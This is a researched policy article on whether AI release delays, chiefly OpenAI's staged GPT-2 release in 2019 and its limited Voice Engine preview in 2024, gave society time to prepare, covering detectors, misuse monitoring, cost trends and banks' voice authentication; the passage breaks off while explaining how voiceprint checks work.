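# Release delays and withheld AI features: did society use the time to prepare?

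## What is a release delay supposed to give society?

AI developers sometimes announce a finished capability but hold it back, saying that society needs time to prepare. OpenAI did this in March 2024 with Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI chose to "preview but not widely release" the tool. It still urged others to prepare for voice cloning by phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts, exploring legal protection for people's voices, teaching the public what AI can fake, and spreading techniques for tracing where a recording came from.

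AI developers have delayed releases since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped that the pauses would give researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to get used to trusting what they read a little less. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their software.

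*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, described the GPT-2 release plan as an attempt to allow time for bias testing, for preparation against misuse and for society to adapt. A developer can test for bias on its own, but adaptation depends on people the developer doesn't control, such as bank managers, editors, election officials, software maintainers and legislators. Whether a delay served its stated purpose therefore depends mostly on what those people did during it.

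### Ways of holding back

How a developer holds a capability back settles what outsiders have to work with in the meantime.

In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions of a model before stronger ones and pauses in between to watch for harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places this method near the closed end of a scale of six levels of access. It notes that the pauses have no standard length, although serious research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Anyone can examine how the weaker version works, build detectors for its output and guess what the next version will do. But a harmless small model is imperfect evidence about a large one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's measured performance, which improves smoothly, from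 its practical capabilities, which can appear abruptly.

In a limited preview, such as Voice Engine's, the developer shows a capability publicly but lets only a few testers use it. Those testers get the full capability, which is what a bank would want for checking its own defences. But the developer picks the testers, and it may pick them for other reasons. The early partners that OpenAI named included no banks and were using the model for reading lessons, video translation, training health workers and giving speech to people who had lost their own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed having a neutral board choose the testers, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, raised a similar problem with Mythos Preview, which is that the value of a head start for defenders depends on how well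 the defenders are chosen.

A model released to a few people can also become available to everyone. Solaiman warned that testers can share their screens, their log-ins or the model file itself. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model file, but the file leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

A developer may also withhold a working feature from everyone outside the company. Meta did this with its speech model Voicebox in 2023, citing the potential for misuse without pointing to specific harms, according to The Independent. Microsoft called its own voice-cloning model, VALL-E 2, purely a research project and said it had no plans to build it into a product or open it to the public. Outsiders can't test a withheld feature, but they know that someone has made it work, which is enough for some purposes.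 For example, a bank can reconsider whether to accept a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of identity without having a copy of VALL-E 2.

Developers also mix these forms within a single model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine had been supplying ChatGPT's preset voices since September 2023. The public already had the model, in a sense, but couldn't feed in a stranger's voice, so the dates that matter are those of the capability, not the model.

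### Delay is not adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for what should happen during a delay. It describes harm as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and an initial harm leads to wider damage. A developer or government can intervene early in the chain by changing the capability or limiting who has it. Societal adaptation covers the rest of the chain, where the aim is to reduce the damage from a capability on the assumption that it will spread.

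Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written to fool one particular person. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write many such messages, hoping to steal an arms manufacturer's files and sell them to a foreign state.

The manufacturer can try avoidance, which makes the harmful use harder or less rewarding. For instance, it might make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. Defence makes the messages that still arrive less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise them. Remedy limits the harm after a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues suggested that the company keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of stolen files could not rely on them.

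None of these measures requires anyone to restrict an AI model. Bernardi and colleagues classed staged release separately, as an intervention on the spread of a capability, and recommended it because it gives society more time to adapt. If nobody uses that time, the delay only postpones the harm. This is much less useful than preparing for it, but still has some value, since six months without a new kind of fraud spares six months' worth of victims.

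The distinction also shows how much a delay requires of people. Societies usually adapt after the damage has begun to show, and often slowly. Bernardi and colleagues pointed out that measures against smoking took decades to arrive after its consequences were widely understood. A release delay relies on people adapting earlier, by spending money and effort on a harm that few of them have yet seen. Bernardi and colleagues also gave three reasons why a known remedy may go unused: too few people share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the money or skill to act, or countries fail to coordinate. A public warning helps people understand the problem, but it doesn't supply the staff a regulator lacks.

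### Why restriction only buys time

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policy can hope to keep track of the few developers at the frontier but cannot keep a fixed capability scarce for long. Building the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, matching it keeps getting cheaper. The dangers people worry about, such as a model helping a novice attack a power grid, require only a fixed level of ability, so a developer or state cannot count on withholding a dangerous capability for as long as society needs to prepare.

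She compared this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, the controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Pilz and colleagues had explained the economics earlier. Chips and algorithms improve year after year, so the money a developer spends on training computation buys more performance. The budget needed to reach a given level of performance also falls, which they called the access effect.

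By their figures, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching that accuracy roughly every six and a half months (1/9 + 1/24 ≈ 1/6.5), which would turn $1,000 into about $6 over four years. In the prices they recorded, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost of training language models seems to have fallen at a similar rate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months.

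The figures for 2026 are no more encouraging. The usual measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives six to seven months for October 2026. Open-weight models that match closed ones can also be far cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28, at list prices, with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

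Toner still favoured caution. She proposed treating the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. This window runs from the first credible public warning about a capability to the date when anyone can get something comparable. She saw two ways to lengthen it. Limited restriction makes the window end later, as when companies keep new models private and open equivalents follow only after a lag. Better forecasting makes it start earlier. Her example was AI companies' trials of how much a model helps people towards making a biological weapon, since a worrying result can prompt preparations before anyone has a dangerous model.

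A rival view holds that the window hardly matters because whoever has the newest models can always use them to defend against older ones. Toner granted that this will work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues were wary of relying on it because in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a better model. Distribution is also a problem because, as Toner said on a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a disaffected teenager can pick up a new model much faster than thousands of infrastructure operators can work through their old code. A water company gains little from even an excellent defensive model if it has no product built on it and no staff to run it. Toner also conceded that the window may be too short if AI advances fast enough, and she did not offer adaptation as the answer to risks from AI systems that escape human control.

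### The arithmetic of a delay

How much time does a particular delay add? Let *r* be the date on which the developer releases the capability and *c* the date of the first comparable product from anyone else. The public gets the capability on whichever date comes first, which is min(*r*, *c*). If the developer moves its release from *r*₀ to a later date *r*₁, the time gained is

min(*r*₁, *c*) − min(*r*₀, *c*).

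If the rival arrives after *r*₁, the public waits for the full length of the delay. If it arrives between *r*₀ and *r*₁, the gain ends on its arrival date, *c*. If it had already arrived by *r*₀, there is no gain.

Suppose a developer could release a tool today but waits nine months, and a rival releases an equivalent after six. The delay postpones the availability of such a tool by only six months, although the developer forgoes nine months of sales. If the banks exposed to the tool need eight months to replace a security check, they will still be two months short when the rival's product goes on sale, even if they start on the day of the announcement and work without a pause.

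The window is min(*r*, *c*) − *w*, where *w* is the date of the first credible warning. In the table, only one thing changes at a time, and dates are given in months from when the developer could have released.

| Situation (invented) | Warning *w* | Developer's release *r* | Rival's release *c* | Window | Eight months of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Not begun |
| Nine-month delay | 0 | 9 | 6 | 6 | Two months short |
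| Fifteen-month delay | 0 | 15 | 6 | 6 | Two months short |
| Nine-month delay, earlier warning | −2 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Just finished |
| Nine-month delay, slower rival | 0 | 9 | 12 | 9 | Finished with a month to spare |

In this example, six more months of restraint by the developer achieve nothing, while a warning two months earlier closes the gap. This illustrates Toner's case for forecasting. It also means that the length of a delay, the figure companies and newspapers tend to mention, is a poor measure of the time anyone gained.

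An announcement can do some good even when the delay adds no time. If the rival's product had come out a month before the developer was ready, holding back until month 9 would not change what the public could get. But a statement from a famous company may reach a bank that had never heard of the rival, and a company that gives up revenue to make its point may be easier to believe. OpenAI wrote that people needed to understand where voice technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". It added in a later post that it had been showing the technology to policymakers since the summer of 2023, months before the public preview. Whatever followed from such warnings should be credited to the warning rather than the delay, because a developer could in principle have issued the warning and released the product on the same day.

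The formula assumes the developer can't influence *c*, but competitors may learn from an impressive demonstration that the product is possible and that people want it, which may bring *c* forward. Competitors might also follow the developer's example and wait, which could push *c* back. Deciding whether a rival's product is "comparable" takes judgement when it is a little worse, costs more or needs a skilled user. A leak such as Stable Diffusion's can set *c* without any rival having built anything. And min(*r*, *c*) is the date for the general public, so a capable thief may have the model earlier.

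### Five tests

Much happens in any nine months, so a developer can later cite some of it as proof that the delay worked. A stricter standard has five requirements.

1. Someone outside the developer acted. Filters, watermarks and usage rules that the developer adds to its own product may be valuable, but they are not adaptation by society.
2. The action addressed this capability. A bank that stops accepting voices as proof of identity has responded to voice cloning. A government that publishes a general AI strategy in the same month probably hasn't.
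3. There is a trail from the action back to the warning or to early access. The best evidence is an organisation that cites the announcement as its reason, or a defence that its makers built with the withheld model.
4. The work was finished before wide availability, meaning before min(*r*, *c*). A bill in committee protects nobody, and neither does a technical standard that no camera or website yet supports.
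5. There is evidence that the action reduced harm.

The trail in the third test is easy to overestimate, because banks, legislatures and software companies had their own reasons to worry about AI, and many had plans under way before any developer made an announcement. Showing that the delay mattered, and not just the warning, also requires that the work was unfinished at min(*r*₀, *c*), when the public would otherwise have had the capability, and finished by min(*r*₁, *c*). If a bank completed its change before the first date, it would have been ready without the delay. If it finished after the second, the delay was too short, though the head start may still have limited the damage.

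Evidence of reduced harm is the scarcest kind. Bernardi and colleagues treat measurement as part of adaptation, in which society identifies a risk, chooses and implements a response, checks whether it works, and then scales, changes or drops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found efforts to build resilience against AI risks uneven and largely untested. One difficulty is that prevented fraud leaves no record, so an evaluator needs a comparison, such as losses at banks that changed their checks against losses at banks that did not. Without one, the evaluator can't tell whether a measure completed on time had any effect.

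## What was done in the nine months that GPT-2 was held back?

GPT-2 is a language model that writes a continuation when given the start of a text. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using about 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model on 14 February, reported that GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, and that about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share risky work, quotes the sample that impressed many readers at the time. OpenAI gave the model two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it added a biologist called Jorge Pérez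 from the University of La Paz and gave the unicorns four horns.

OpenAI feared that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would make it cheaper. OpenAI also noted that it could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a narrower body of text) to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

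In its announcement, OpenAI asked little of people outside AI research. It suggested that the public would need to become more sceptical of online text, that governments should track the spread and effects of AI more systematically, and, in a footnote, that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. The delay was meant mainly to give AI researchers time to discuss whether and how to publish such systems. Nothing in the announcement was as specific as OpenAI's 2024 advice that banks should phase out voice authentication.

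### Four releases

In February OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May. The model sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI first miscounted these, so older accounts list the two smallest models at 117 million and 345 million parameters.

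| Date in 2019 | Size | Published with it | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text | Researchers could experiment with a small model, while the larger ones might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Samples written by all four sizes, and a simple detector | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
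| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models, and a report on the first six months | There was little evidence of misuse, people had found good uses for the smaller models, and OpenAI had learned from its partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector | The text was only slightly more convincing than before, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Other groups' ability to build similar models mattered more to OpenAI's release decisions as the year went on. By November other groups had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the AI community a complete example of a staged release. Solaiman and colleagues accepted in the report accompanying the final model that secrecy could no longer work because a motivated group could reproduce GPT-2. A senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that how common similar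 models had become contributed to the decision to release.

Shevlane estimated that the delay gained about four to seven months, after which a malicious user could have downloaded something close to the full model elsewhere. The last part of the nine months therefore made OpenAI's experiment tidier without further protecting society from the capability.

### What the partners found

In May, OpenAI began sharing the unreleased models with selected outside researchers, and by August it had four partner institutions. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was examining how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was investigating whether detectors still work after someone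 fine-tunes the model.

These partners worked under a contract that limited them to approved research. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the contract required an update every four weeks, gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript before it went to a publisher, and let OpenAI refuse permission only on safety grounds. The November report included results from Cornell and Middlebury, while the work at Oregon and Texas was still going on.

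In the first Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave each model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real articles. OpenAI's August update reported a wider gap for one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2's stories and 83% for the newspaper's. Because a person chose the best stories, the study showed what a propagandist could achieve by selecting from a model's output, but was less informative about websites flooded with machine-written text that nobody had selected.

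The second study used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

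The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small increase as a reason for releasing the full model. That reasoning is reasonable if people post whatever the model writes, but weaker if they pick the best output, since 19 of the 200 readers gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next size down. Kreps and McCain expected the difference in averages to become significant with more respondents. All the stories were based on a single news event, and the readers were better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general.

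Readers' explanations of their ratings are perhaps more useful to anyone planning a defence. Several suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Many noticed errors or missing sources but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. One reader did object to a version in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two long nuclear wars. Solaiman and colleagues took the results as a reason to invest in educating the public about language models, but didn't describe anyone doing so.

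At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing, one each for white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, jihadism and anarchism. They gave each copy the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then fed the last sentence of its answer back in three times to get a longer text. They collected about 50 texts from each copy. Keyword counts and automatic sorting by topic showed that the texts mostly kept to the vocabulary and positions of their sources, with occasional lapses. One white supremacist text called for the destruction of Christianity for a few lines before returning to the ideology's usual targets.

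The Middlebury group also ran a small sample of these texts through an existing detector called Grover, which missed most of them because of the fine-tuning. Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so the researchers thought an analyst would still have grounds for suspicion if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network. This works only if false alarms are much rarer than 1%, which a small sample can't establish. The group considered real-time detection of fake extremist text unrealistic for the time being.

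### How good were the detectors?

OpenAI published its first detector in May, a simple statistical program that looked at how often words and pairs of words occurred. On a test where half the passages were GPT-2's and guessing would score 50%, it classified 88% of passages correctly for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. The scores rose to 97% and 93% when OpenAI restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely options for each next word, a common setting that makes the text tidier but more predictable.

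The November detector used RoBERTa, a language model better suited to classifying text than to writing it, and identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy passed 90% only when a passage reached roughly 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Accuracy also depended on the settings used to generate the text with GPT-2, though training the detector on text from a mixture of settings helped.

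Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on a large model's writing also worked well on a small model's, but one trained on a small model's writing did worse on a large model's. In a staged release, defenders who have received only the weaker versions may therefore build a detector that fails on the strongest one. OpenAI had partly dealt with this in May by publishing text from all four sizes of GPT-2, about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Anyone could use these samples to train a detector for the full model without having the model.

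In August, OpenAI estimated that 95% accuracy was not enough and that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%, because most writing online was human. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time for each kind. It would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in every six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9%, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones, which a team of moderators might be able to sort out.

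Determined writers could also evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the May detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing a detector lets such writers practise evading it. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a message other than its words).

Other researchers also studied how to detect machine-written text. Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR, a tool that highlights words according to how predictable they are to a language model. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that paid online workers did no better than chance at spotting machine text, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better. Text generated by choosing each word from a short list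 of likely ones was the hardest for people to detect but the easiest for programs. A person and a program checking together could therefore catch some of each other's mistakes.

OpenAI released its 95% detector at the same time as the full model, too late for any website to install it during the delay. The May samples, the simpler detector and GLTR came out early enough to be useful.

### Watching for misuse

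OpenAI also spent the nine months looking for people trying to abuse the models already available. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and talked to security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill, from curious amateurs, to programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as those working for states.

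The monitors found people discussing misuse in public forums, but only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse. They attributed much of the discussion to the press coverage in February, and it had declined by mid-May. Participants tended to know little about machine learning. Some talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the monitors saw nobody writing code to do it.

Monitoring open forums would have missed the people OpenAI had most reason to worry about. State agencies and sophisticated criminals do not usually plan there, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The inactivity of amateurs is also weak evidence about the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because for most of the period they had only smaller versions. They may have lost interest because those versions were too weak, in which case the restriction was working. Or spammers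 may have had cheaper methods and would have ignored the full model too. The monitoring couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI counted the lack of misuse as a reason to release the full model.

### Defences in use

The detectors and surveys were research that someone still had to put to use. OpenAI did, however, warn companies that disinformation campaigns might target, activists working on online abuse, and the Global Engagement Center, the American government's office against foreign propaganda. In June it testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text.

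Solaiman and colleagues named no platform, newsroom, school or government that had begun using a new defence against machine-written text by November. Such defences may still have existed, since this is only OpenAI's account and large platforms keep many details of their work against abuse private. But OpenAI was explaining how the delay had helped others "adapt and react", and a working defence would have been an obvious example to give.

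The most practical protection that Solaiman and colleagues discussed was in place before GPT-2. Large platforms look for abuse partly through metadata, such as how quickly an account posts, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. These signals can expose a spam network whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. The researchers' examples from Facebook and Twitter dated from 2017 and 2018, so GPT-2 can't have prompted these measures. They expected that more organisations, including some in education, might need to collect such data in future.

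Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon prepared a Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019, with a steering committee from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities. The contest covered faked video but not text. The wider discussion of responsible publication may have influenced it.

Grover is the closest thing to a defence that can be linked to the announcement. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built the model to write fake news, then adapted it to detect fake news. Its largest version identified text written by Grover models with 92% accuracy, and the team released the detectors in May. But Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the team had built its own model because OpenAI offered too little access to GPT-2. OpenAI's warning therefore seems to have helped, while withholding the model made the work harder.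 Zellers also conceded that a detector would matter only if platforms installed it and readers wanted to know what was fake.

Apart from the short time, a simpler reason so little reached practical use may be that GPT-2 didn't threaten any specific procedure. A bank that accepts a voice as a password, by contrast, can see which procedure a voice-cloning tool will break. GPT-2 was expected to worsen several existing nuisances at some uncertain date, and the people watching for this reported that it hadn't happened.

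### New habits among AI laboratories

The delay had a clearer effect on how AI researchers published their work. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI organised a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing a paper, but they didn't agree. One participant, who had just designed a review process for a large laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check. In June, OpenAI and the Partnership began a longer project on publication norms.

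Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which then made conversational software, trained its own GPT-2 and declined to release a larger version before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did much the same, though it said the danger was overemphasised. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and kept its file private, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. In early 2020, Google and Microsoft also held back their own language models.

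Even Salesforce, which chose to release a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019 rather than withhold it, felt it had to justify itself. Before the release, it consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who supplied a list of questions about possible consequences. Salesforce answered them privately. Shevlane asked to see the answers and was refused. He thought the company's paper made the process sound more like public consultation than it was.

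Lawfare, a website on law and national security, credited OpenAI with starting a needed discussion, regardless of whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) took up the subject in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, exploring how differing beliefs and values lead people to different views on what to publish. These changes were real and easy to trace to OpenAI's decision, but they could only slow the spread of the next model. They did not help readers or moderators cope with one that was already out.

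### The objections

Many academics who worked on language thought OpenAI had exaggerated. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of OpenAI's previous model, and its lead on standard tests was sometimes small. On one collection of Wikipedia articles it scored 17.5 against a previous best of 18.3, where a lower score means better prediction. One researcher joked on Twitter that this small improvement must be what made GPT-2 dangerous.

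The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) replied in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that these critics had missed the point. Jeremy Howard had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models and had warned about their misuse before, but the wider public took notice only when OpenAI showed what the models could do. He thought that proving something is possible is often the most important step in a technology. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it did not know whether the decision was right.

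Critics also complained that OpenAI wanted attention. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, and others suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI". OpenAI had added to the suspicion by briefing journalists in advance, so reporters knew about the model before most scientists did. OpenAI answered that it was running an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research.

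Shevlane's interviews suggest that the critics were partly right that OpenAI wanted attention, although employees gave a different motive for wanting it. A senior employee recalled that OpenAI wanted to withhold the model both because people might misuse it and as a symbol. Its reasoning was that AI was improving quickly, and laboratories wouldn't be ready when it mattered if they didn't start changing their habits while doing so still seemed slightly ridiculous. OpenAI's staff had also noticed a January post in which Google listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model, and they wanted to shape the discussion first. Shevlane observed that a laboratory in this position can hardly win, because calling its model unusually dangerous also implies that the model is unusually good.

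The most substantial objection was that withholding GPT-2 obstructed the people who might have found defences. EFF, the American digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks but no rigorous assessment of them. It said withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks, while powerful actors could recreate it anyway, and it wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics. The Gradient's open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that refusing to publish would not contain a technology that others could rediscover within months or years. A reply in the same online magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

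Howard estimated that training a model like GPT-2 in a month would take 80 graphics processors and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He welcomed the delay this would create, which would give everyone at least a couple of months of "breathing room", and compared it to computer security, where people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details. But he noted that a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, whereas small organisations that wanted to study or resist such a campaign could not. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

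OpenAI responded to the complaint about access with its partnership programme. The programme included only four institutions, although the question touched on politics, crime, education and psychology. Each additional partner made a leak or theft more likely, and each contract took long negotiation. According to Shevlane, a member of OpenAI's policy staff alarmed a colleague in April 2019 by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

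Wider sharing would not necessarily have produced better defences, however. One researcher whom Shevlane interviewed said that universal access to early nuclear technology would not have produced a good defence against nuclear weapons. Shevlane agreed that scientists sometimes had too much faith in openness, but concluded that OpenAI's plan would have been stronger with a better way for outsiders to study the model. One reason is that the Grover team and two of the students who copied GPT-2 had first wanted access for research, so by refusing them, OpenAI encouraged the copying it was trying to delay.

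### In hindsight

Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. In his view, it slowed the model's spread and several laboratories cooperated, but too many people were able to build a similar model. He also saw it as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who argued that a technology's effects become clear only once it is too widespread to control. OpenAI hoped to learn about the effects sooner by releasing small models, and to slow down the irreversible part of the process. It did learn something, mainly about the model and the readers of its text, but it had much less opportunity to learn how organisations would respond, because the feared flood of generated text did not come that year.

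Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him arguing that risks forecast from a sound understanding of the technology will materialise at some point. But he thought forecasters were bad at judging the timing, scale and severity of those risks. He compared the problem to an investor being right about a market but running out of money before it turns. A school or newspaper needs to know the timing, scale and severity of a risk to decide whether to pay for a defence.

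In another passage, reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark recommended that governments favor a few policies that would be useful in any future over policies designed for one feared scenario. He warned that governments rarely give back powers they have received. But he stood by the original suggestion that they monitor the spread and abilities of AI systems, which also depends less on being right about any particular date.

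GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was in some ways easier to misuse than GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and readers generally could not tell its news articles from real ones. Users could get it to do many new tasks by typing an instruction and a few examples, with no fine-tuning. The amateurs on forums in 2019 had lacked the technical skill to do much with GPT-2, but they would have needed far less skill to use GPT-3.

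With GPT-3, OpenAI also changed its method of release. It kept the model on its own computers and let customers send text to it through an online interface, or API. OpenAI could then monitor how people used the model, vet companies that wanted to build products on it and cut off anyone who broke the rules, none of which is possible once somebody has downloaded a model. GPT-3 also took longer to replicate because it cost much more to train than GPT-2. Academics could study the model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, though they could examine its behaviour more easily than its inner workings.

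## Did banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity?

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, the first step it urged was phasing out voice authentication. Banks could do this by themselves. A bank knows whether it uses such a check and can switch it off without waiting for a new law or invention, so if public warnings can get institutions to prepare, this one should have worked.

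Several of the largest banks and brokers in the United States and Britain still accepted a voice as proof of identity in 2025 and 2026, and Bank of Ireland announced a new voice system only weeks after the warning. Some firms, though, seem to have changed how much else they check along with the voice.

### What OpenAI held back, and what it has released since

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and began private tests with outside partners about a year later. By training on recordings paired with transcripts, the model learns how different people would pronounce a given text. To copy a new speaker, it needs a 15-second recording and its transcript. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result sounds like that speaker reading the new text. OpenAI explained in June 2024 that the model doesn't need retraining for each speaker, so copying another voice takes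 little more than a short recording.

OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 developers through an application process. According to The Japan Times, it let in about ten instead, after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. The partners needed each speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that AI had generated the voice, and could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also said that any wide release of voice cloning should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

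In June 2024 OpenAI said it would limit GPT-4o, a newer model that produces speech directly, to preset voices. It later offered voice cloning to some paying customers as Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" on 22 December 2025, aimed at companies that want a recognisable voice for their brand. Customers still had to be eligible and go through OpenAI's account or sales staff.

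The same limit still applied in October 2026, four years after OpenAI built the model, so members of the public could not give it a stranger's voice. OpenAI asked eligible customers for two recordings, one of the speaker reading a set consent sentence and one of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. It allowed each organisation 20 such voices. Any developer who paid for OpenAI's models could invent a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, but was not allowed to request a named person's voice.

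The consent recording implements the first of the two safeguards, but it resembles the check that OpenAI wants banks to abandon. OpenAI compares the voices in the two recordings and rejects the request if they come from different speakers. Someone who had already cloned the victim's voice with another company's tool could presumably use the clone to record the consent sentence. Vetting customers is probably the stronger protection, since a fraudster would have to get past that as well.

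### How a voiceprint check works

A bank first needs a sample of the customer's voice to compare with later calls. Some banks ask the customer to repeat a phrase such as "my voice is my password", while others take the sample from ordinary conversation. According to First Horizon's *Secured authentication with the unique characteristics of your voice*, the American bank enrols consumer account holders when they call unless they opt out, and its system captures over a hundred characteristics while they talk. The software turns these measurements into a stored numerical pattern called a voiceprint.

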